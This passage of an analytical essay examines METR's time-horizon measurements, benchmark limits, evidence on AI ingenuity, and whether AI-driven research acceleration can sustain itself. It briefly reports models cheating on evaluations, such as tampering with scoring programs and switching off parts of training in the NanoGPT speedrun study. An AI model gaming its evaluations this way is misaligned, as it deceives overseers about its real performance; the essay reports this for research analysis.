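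Lewis finds the first way of counting absurd because it makes a routine upgrade a greater advance than the whole history of computing before it. The same is true of any steady doubling, since the latest doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined. Nobody finds it absurd that an economy that has doubled in size has added as much annual output as all its earlier growth put together, because that statistic is meant to measure output. But the trend argument is about intelligence, and hardly anyone would say that Opus 4.6 was more than twice as intelligent as Opus 4.5.

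He suggests that the exponential may come from how long people take on harder tasks. A task slightly beyond someone's ability takes them several times as long as one within it, and a much harder one can take weeks of study. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, then linear gains in a model's ability will show up as exponential growth in its horizon. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on some tasks from maintaining METR's code. On this account, doublings are a better unit than hours, and the steep rise in the chart of hours largely reflects how much longer people take as tasks get harder.

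The time a software task takes humans predicts fairly well whether a model will succeed at it. *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus, 2025) therefore goes too far, at least for software, in calling human time a flawed measure of difficulty. But METR found only a low correlation between human time and model success on video-understanding tasks.

### Are all doublings equal?

Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this in October 2026 by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with one that can bend. The bent line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in that range, how long a task takes a person barely helps predict whether a model can do it. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all twelve measures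 they tried, the bent line also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

As Fithian acknowledges, this doesn't undermine the finding of exponential growth. The procedure never uses release dates to estimate horizons, so it can't have created the trend. The analysis also gives METR's numbers some unexpected support, because the general ability scores it estimates for each model correlate almost perfectly with the logarithms of METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996). METR's figures may be better as ability scores than as measurements in human hours.

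A doubling then has a definite meaning. If p is the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task of length t, METR's curve can be written as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

If β is the same for every model, each doubling of h adds β ln 2 to the left-hand side and so multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task in the suite. This gives an interval scale for performance on METR's tasks. Lewis allows that a carefully constructed test could provide such a scale, but objects that it would measure the wrong thing. Success on test questions need not rise in step with the ability they are supposed to represent, so his second link is still not established.

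### The people behind the human times

METR's human times come from a small group. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, reports that for the main collection of tasks METR hired 140 engineers, primarily through its employees' professional network. The original study used 286 of their successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. He objects that nobody can generalise from three people to all software engineers, and that METR paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more. (It also paid bonuses for finishing successfully and quickly, which pull in the opposite direction.)

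Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, addressed several criticisms of this kind in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which METR (2026) published in January. He agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, and that different conventions for computing human times could shift the horizons by more than a quarter. In his view, the important thing was to be consistent. The paper's aim was to estimate the long-run slope, and the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times can have little effect on it.

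ErnestScribbler's check in November 2026 supports him, because the doubling time hardly changed even when the horizons more than doubled. Allowing for uncertainty about the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a statement like "this model can do five hours of a programmer's work", but not to distrust the doubling time.

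An error that changes with the length of the task is still the exception, and it is hard to rule out because METR has few measured human times for long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* counts 96 tasks with measured human times in METR's two main collections, only 27 of which take more than an hour. Kwa reports that a colleague warned that METR could have misjudged the acceleration in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong.

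Witkin also worries that models have memorised solutions, since about a third of the tasks in the main collection have public solutions. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) removed the roughly 15% of its newer suite that it had made public. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, which fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had scored extremely well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

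Defenders of METR often argue that other domains show similar trends. Witkin replies, in a comment on Transformer, that those measurements have the same sources of error, since annotators guessed many of the human times and AI companies tune their models for all of the tests. This is a fair reason not to count each additional domain as independent confirmation.

### Success half the time

The headline horizons use a success rate of 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus objects that generative AI's main weakness has been unreliability, which a graph with such a low threshold doesn't address. An assistant that fails half its assignments needs someone to check everything it does.

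A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The numbers in METR's March note imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Even 80% is low for most uses, and Kwa says that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more. METR's formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of around 20 seconds, but this figure is unreliable because the logistic curve fits very easy tasks badly. Kwa says that METR can't estimate 99% horizons without about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could get above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

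So there is no trend to extrapolate at the reliability many jobs require. There is a trend at 80% reliability, and it rises at a similar rate to the trend at 50%. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models can do tasks of a given length at 80% reliability a little over a year after they can do them at 50%. The reliability objection is much stronger against the claim that AI can now do a day's work than against the claim that AI is steadily getting better.

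METR also has to decide what counts as a success, because models sometimes cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, 30 of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if those attempts count as successes, 30% if they count as failures and 43% if METR discards them. The 50% horizon is above eight hours under the first rule and below it under the other two. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider the results robust.

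### Beyond the last data point

Extrapolation starts from the newest models, where the measurements are least reliable. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from 14 and a half hours (the figure before the correction, as he recalled it) to eight or twenty. METR also found that if it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though a better record should not lower the score. The horizon fell because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the original fitted curve shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

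METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the amount.

Even perfect measurements of present models would not show which curve to extend. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. The curves fit equally well and are similar over the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

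Growth curves that look alike at first can later diverge widely. If every doubling takes four months, ten doublings take forty months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and after forty months the horizon is infinite. Over the first two or three doublings, the two curves are hard to tell apart. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for the second kind of growth, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on task length, so the horizon must at some point outrun any exponential. But the data provide little evidence about when this would happen or how sharply. In a forecasting model by the group AI Futures, changing the parameter for this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

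Fithian adds that there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the present pattern. The longest tasks in METR's January suite take people about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty could again rise more slowly with human time, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, and models would then quickly progress to tasks that take people weeks or months. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, which would slow their progress.

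### If the data give only an order

If Lewis is right, the measurements can rank systems by capability but can't show how much more capable one is than another. They therefore can't support claims about the pace of progress, such as "AI is improving exponentially", "progress has doubled in speed" or "progress is slowing down". These claims all compare the sizes of gaps between systems, so a rescaling that preserves the ranking can turn any of them into another.

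A forecast with a date can avoid part of the problem by using the test's own units. The paper extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, and Kwa counts this among its most important results. A model reaches that mark on the same day whether the chart shows hours, doublings or any other rescaling that preserves order. But the forecaster must still choose which curve to extend. If the horizon is one working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month in the middle of 2027. Somebody must also show that reaching the mark matters. Amodei's claim that AI will surpass people at nearly every task within a few years needs a similar mark on a test, and a reason to think that a system which reaches it can do nearly everything. Lewis would rather ask narrower questions and answer them with concrete evidence, such as incidents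 and insurance premiums for the risk of cyberattacks. For AI as a whole, he thinks economic indicators are the least bad summary.

The claim that very intelligent systems will *eventually* exist is weakened much less, because it doesn't depend on a rate of progress. Later systems have beaten earlier ones on nearly every broad test, and no order-preserving rescaling can change that. But we can't infer from this order how far the improvement will go. For example, replacing every score x with x/(1 + x) keeps the models in the same order but puts a ceiling of 1 on scores that had no ceiling. The claim therefore still needs separate support for premise 4.

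## Does progress on checkable tasks extend to ingenuity and judgment?

The time horizon and the ECI both rest almost entirely on tasks whose results can be checked quickly. But premise 2 covers ingenuity, which is also needed for work that can't be checked quickly, such as deciding which scientific problem to work on for the next three years.

### Why training favours tasks with a quick check

Once a language model has learnt to predict text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a scorer rewards its successes. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, the scorer gives attempt i a reward r_i, and the procedure makes that attempt more or less likely in future in proportion to

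A_i = r_i − r̄

where r̄ is the average reward of the group. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one coding problem and two of them pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for the two good programs and −0.25 for the other six. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Developers repeat this over enormous numbers of attempts, so scoring each attempt must take little time and few resources. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds. A team might need a year to find out whether a proposed research direction was good, and the procedure would need that answer for all eight proposals.

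People or another model can grade the proposals instead, but the procedure then rewards whatever the grader rates highly. Random grading mistakes average out and only slow the learning down, but if the grader regularly overrates proposals because they are written confidently, the model learns to write that way.

The record so far fits this account. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, with striking results where answers are easy to verify. For instance, the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25% in under a year. The method is harder to apply to other work, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

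The features that make a task good for training also make it good for a benchmark, so benchmarks mostly cover the kind of work where training is most effective. Benchmark scores could therefore rise much faster than ability at other work. The same caution applies to the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that an index of easily verified tasks might exaggerate the real improvement.

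The gains may still carry over to ingenuity and judgment. A model trained on coding problems can learn to check its own work, split a problem into parts and abandon an approach that isn't working, and these skills are useful in any research project. But the training never directly rewards it for picking a problem worth solving.

### How METR's tasks differ from real work

In their original paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Witkin quotes from the list to argue that the tasks are unrealistic.

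- A program scores every task, which makes the tasks less open-ended and leaves less need for value judgments.
- No task involves other agents, with whom the model would have to coordinate or compete.
- Few tasks require the model to be economical with a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish mistakes.
- The surroundings mostly stay as they are unless the model changes them.

These differences probably make the tasks easier than real work. But they also make the tasks easier for people, and a time horizon already accounts for this because it measures tasks by how long they take people. The comparison overstates the models' ability only if removing the simplifications hurts their performance more than people's.

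Kwa, West and colleagues rated many of their tasks for messiness, using features like those on the list. Models did worse on messy tasks than human completion times alone would predict, but they improved at about the same rate on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. This gives the trend argument some support, though even the messiest tasks in the suite were much tidier than writing a research paper.

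In a later note for METR, Kwa adds that horizons vary between fields by orders of magnitude. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceive images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Whether the coffee got made is easy to check, so being easy to check isn't enough to make a task easy for AI.

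Kwa also mentions a result from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, that he can't explain. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though the price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need.

His description of how people write benchmarks points to another bias. METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Its suite therefore tends to leave out work that nobody expects a model to manage soon. This includes work that is far too long and, as Lee stresses in the newsletter Understanding AI, work that is not well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

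### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models design new evaluations of AI, which is similar to a METR researcher's own job, and METR's researchers score the designs. A good evaluation has to measure something important, resist cheating and distinguish strong models from weak ones, and no program can check for all of that.

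Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". It also reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If both reports are right, a model can clear the bar without yet producing an evaluation that METR would want to run.

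The change in the ratings is evidence that judgment is improving, but two verbal ratings can't establish how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. One likely obstacle is that every new data point takes up the time of people qualified to judge.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September, probably for the same or a very similar task. Such a dataset lets researchers measure a model's judgment by comparing its ratings with people's. This works only while models are worse judges than the raters, because a model with better judgment would disagree with them and score lower.

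Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. One would also expect these results if judgment improves mainly as a by-product of training on other things.

### New proofs and unfamiliar games

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI systems can produce something new. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. On a fixed budget, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. That would be a miserable mark in an exam, but these are questions whose answers mathematicians did not have, so a model could not simply have memorised the solutions. (Open problems differ a lot in how hard people have tried to solve them, so a count of solutions says little about their difficulty.)

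In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026), so the number of correct new theorems is uncertain. Mathematicians still have to read the manuscripts to judge whether the correct theorems are interesting, because Lean can't check that.

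The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it would be strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know, although it is unclear which ideas were Alpoge's and which were Claude's. No program can check the quality of prose, and thezvi remarks in the same issue that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

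The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can find new solutions. They are only indirect evidence about work that can't be checked quickly, because mathematics with a formal proof is about the easiest work to check.

Indirectly they still count for something. A computer can check a finished proof, but while the proof is under way nothing announces that a promising lemma leads nowhere. Somebody working on a long proof has to judge which approaches deserve more effort, often well before any of them pays off. A system that regularly finds long new proofs probably has some of that judgment, at least within mathematics. (Sheer quantity of search could replace part of it, which is why results on a fixed budget are more informative than results without one.)

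ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model handles unfamiliar situations. It puts the model in game-like environments without instructions or a stated goal, so the model has to work out the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

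The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, both from the same day in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long session.

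The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, because they were tested with the same software. The higher score is also relevant to what a system can do with suitable tools, and it suggests that much of Astra's trouble with the standard software was keeping track of a long game. Both scores show a very steep rise since March, which is hard to explain by memorised solutions. But the games respond to every move immediately, and a model that learns quickly from such feedback may still be poor at choosing a strategy whose results won't be known until next year.

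### Open-ended research

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun shows that a task can be perfectly checkable and still require originality. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so timing the training run shows whether an idea worked. According to The Decoder, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

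METR wanted to compare what humans and AI agents achieve for the same money. It concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people spend roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. In the contributors' experience, most of that time goes to ideas that fail. METR then gave AI models the record-holding code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

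The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no improvement once METR had ruled out random variation. The volunteers' 82 steps each made it about 4% faster on average. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they started from code that people had already optimised for nearly two years.

METR summarises such results in an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value for small improvements, but they then run out of ideas, and above this budget humans are better value. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, while METR puts the total human effort in the speedrun at about $250,000.

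The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many unoriginal. He admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 and called most of the rest parameter tweaking. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

The models tested were already not the newest when METR published the study, which left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 jumped between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so results from the spring may badly understate what agents can do now. The study also tested AI working alone, so it does not show how much the same models help a researcher who supplies the ideas.

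In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a time limit. They gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

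Two cases are a very small sample, and judges who have already answered a question themselves may grade other answers harshly. But the speedrun showed the same pattern. In both studies, the agents wrote working code, which is the part of research that resembles a benchmark, but mostly lacked good ideas.

### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares AI's performance on tests with its performance on real work. Naam uses success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their own companies to calculate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index gives roughly nine and six hours respectively, which is 33 and 41 times as long.

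OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. As a rough check, we can place these rates at the logarithmic midpoints of the two bands, about 170 and 340 minutes, and fit METR's curve through them. The curve gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 16-minute figure matches Naam's, even though he first adjusted OpenAI's data upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

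The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain because it depends on a series of estimates to convert the index into a horizon. If the working week reported for METR's November suite is a 50% horizon, the gap with the 2.2 hours at OpenAI is real but may be closer to 18-fold than 33-fold.

The human times used by METR and OpenAI may also not be comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its human times as those of experts, but on some tasks from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the testers it hired. OpenAI's figures are estimates of how long its own research tasks would take a human. If these assume a researcher who knows the project, a "four-hour task" at OpenAI might count as a forty-hour task at METR, and the difference in baselines could explain most of the gap. Naam mentions the factor of ten and replies that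 the gaps are much larger. They are, but adjusting for the factor of ten would leave about a factor of two to four unexplained, not 33.

The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained, while OpenAI's come from projects that depend on internal code and colleagues' recent decisions. Whether work is checkable or requires judgment explains only part of the variation in success rates in OpenAI's November post. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The last figure is low even though code is easier to test than most work, perhaps because the coding tasks were longer or the code was unusually intricate.

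"Success" has at least two meanings in OpenAI's data. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim was about work under human direction, so it doesn't contradict a horizon of 16 minutes. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data had needed a person to step in. The November rates are for agents working alone, and OpenAI had also changed its method by then, so a trend line should not mix figures from the two posts.

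### Does the gap only cause a delay?

When progress is exponential, a constant-factor gap between benchmarks and real work only adds a fixed delay. If the horizon for work inside companies is shorter than the benchmark horizon by a factor of g, and both double every d months, real work reaches any given level d · log₂(g) months after the benchmarks do. For a factor of 33 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about a year and a half. Naam concedes that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings.

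He answers that the gap is growing. He finds that, at 80% success, the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the forecasts predicted. The same rough fit as above, applied to OpenAI's March and October figures, supports his conclusion but also shows that it depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
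| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real work tasks that agents can complete with 50% success is growing slightly more slowly than the length of benchmark tasks. At 80% success, it is growing much more slowly, because the fitted curve of success against task length became flatter. The agents improved a lot on long tasks, but the fit implies that they still fail at a fair number of short ones. The 50% result is more reliable, because the 80% horizon lies far below the shortest tasks in the table. Success rates can also be compared without the curve. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had done on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at those success rates the length of task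 they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Extended from October, the 50% line reaches a working month of 167 hours in 2029, about two years later than METR's trend, and the 80% line reaches it around 2041. Both lines are based on only two dates, so neither is a very reliable prediction. But they show that a widening gap seriously weakens the case for expecting very capable systems within a few years. It does much less to weaken the claim that they will come eventually, as long as the real-work horizon keeps doubling, however slowly.

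The company data may understate the trend. METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and they probably choose harder ones as the agents improve. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices, rose 62% between September and October, to $2,400, so their habits are changing. If the tasks get harder within each band of length, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. Google has published figures for only one period, so readers cannot tell whether its gap is widening or closing.

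## Will progress continue, and how far could it go?

Suppose that the best model today has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and that the horizon doubles every four months. One forecaster extends this as an exponential. Another expects growth to level off at 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and uses a logistic curve, which looks like an exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. With t as the number of months from today, the two curves are

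exponential: h(t) = 16 · 2^(t/4)

logistic: h(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 61.5 · 2^(−t/4))

| Months from today | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | 115 hours |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 510 hours |
| 36 | 8,192 hours | 893 hours |

Past measurements can't settle which forecaster is right, because the exponential and logistic curves differed by less than 2% a year ago. Another year of data won't help much, since the gap will then be about 11%, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of thirteen. In two years, the exponential will be twice as high as the logistic curve, which will by then have passed half its ceiling. A ceiling of 10,000 hours would delay this by only 13 months.

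Fitting more kinds of curve doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI fitted eight to its capability data to see whether progress had sped up, and constrained several, including the quadratic and the exponential, so that they couldn't bend downwards. That is reasonable when looking for an acceleration, but those curves can't reveal an approaching ceiling.

Premise 3, that the rise will continue, therefore needs an account of what has caused the rise and how long those causes will last.

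### Compute, money and better methods

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It grows when developers spend more, and when chips do more calculation per dollar. Researchers also find methods that reach the same capability with less calculation, which is called algorithmic efficiency. The three multiply:

effective compute = spending × calculation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

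The scaling laws that Amodei points to suggest that each tenfold rise in effective compute brings a roughly similar step in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that every year spending grows 2.5-fold, computation per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 10.5-fold. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still deliver 4.2-fold growth. Because capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, progress would slow by about 40%. The slowdown could be larger, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute.

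Spending has the most obvious limit. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, a training budget of $10 billion becomes nearly $1 trillion in five years, and investors would have to expect to earn that back. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, claims that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending, which has raised fears of a crash and deep cuts. If revenue has levelled off, it did so recently. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September. But the essay is right that companies could run out of money before researchers run out of ideas, and nobody could foresee that from a chart of capabilities.

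### A boost that may fade

Reinforcement learning may be a temporary cause of fast progress. If developers use only 1% of their training compute for it, they can raise that share to 50%, which multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50 on top of any growth in the total. They can't repeat that increase, so compute for reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as total training compute.

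*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that put growth at tenfold a year, considers this explanation and guesses that the rapid scaling probably can't last much more than another year. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from inference scaling, or letting a model do more calculation while it works on a task. Someone has to pay for that calculation on every task, so this source of progress also has a limit.

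Even a temporary speedup leaves a lasting gain. In the post's example, horizons double every three and a half months for two years, then return to the older rate of doubling every seven months. Models' horizons would then be about ten times as long as they would have been without the speedup, and models would stay about two years ahead.

The slowdown hasn't shown up so far. METR's November figure of 3.6 months per doubling and the steady climb of the ECI both suggest that fast growth lasted through most of 2026. This is some evidence against the view that the boost was about to fade, though the year the post allowed for has barely passed.

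A single large jump is harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for the unusual strength of Claude Mythos Preview. One is that Anthropic built a much bigger model. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, so it may be about five times as large, and Anthropic can't keep increasing the size at that rate. Todd rates this as one of the two most plausible explanations. He doubts another, that AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as productive.

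### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined that possibility from inside Anthropic by studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

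METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This rests partly on a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's internal index. The confidence interval for that figure covers only statistical uncertainty. METR is less certain overall and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold.

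The unreleased models matter a good deal here because, as thezvi concedes, one could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9.

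METR had not expected such a result. In a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Findings that contradict an investigator's expectations are slightly more credible. METR also takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

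The cause of the speed-up is much less certain than the speed-up itself. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, Infobae reports, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

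Kwa (2026) instead tried to infer coding agents' effect on researchers' output from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine writes most of it. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

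Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR weighed all this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Those are sensible reasons, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, even though METR says the material allowed several plausible interpretations and its own team disagreed about it.

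Besides its cautions about verifiable tasks and the slow earlier period, METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to causes other than AI. It may also have underestimated it, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects.

### Is it the AI or the money?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. On this account, companies have sped up progress largely by spending more.

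*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports a similar objection to METR's study. Some sceptics observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer this. A company can spend more on experiments, staff and running AI agents that help with research while its training compute grows at the same rate. If Anthropic pays for ten times as much work from its own agents, both AI and the extra money caused the speed-up. The two explanations differ about what would happen if budgets stopped growing. Garicano and Imas would expect progress to slow markedly. If METR is right about the 80%, better models should do more research for the same money, which would make up for some of the loss. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell how much.

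### Does the loop sustain itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models may speed it up further, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Some people reserve the term for AI that designs its successors with no human help. METR did not find AI doing this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic puts the point at which Claude could continuously improve itself in the future, without giving a date.

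AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, but the loop may be too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose that AI which is 1% better raises research output by 0.8%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 0.5% better. The product is 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7% including the first 1%. This loop amplifies progress from other sources and fades when they stop. If the product is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and progress continues without outside help.

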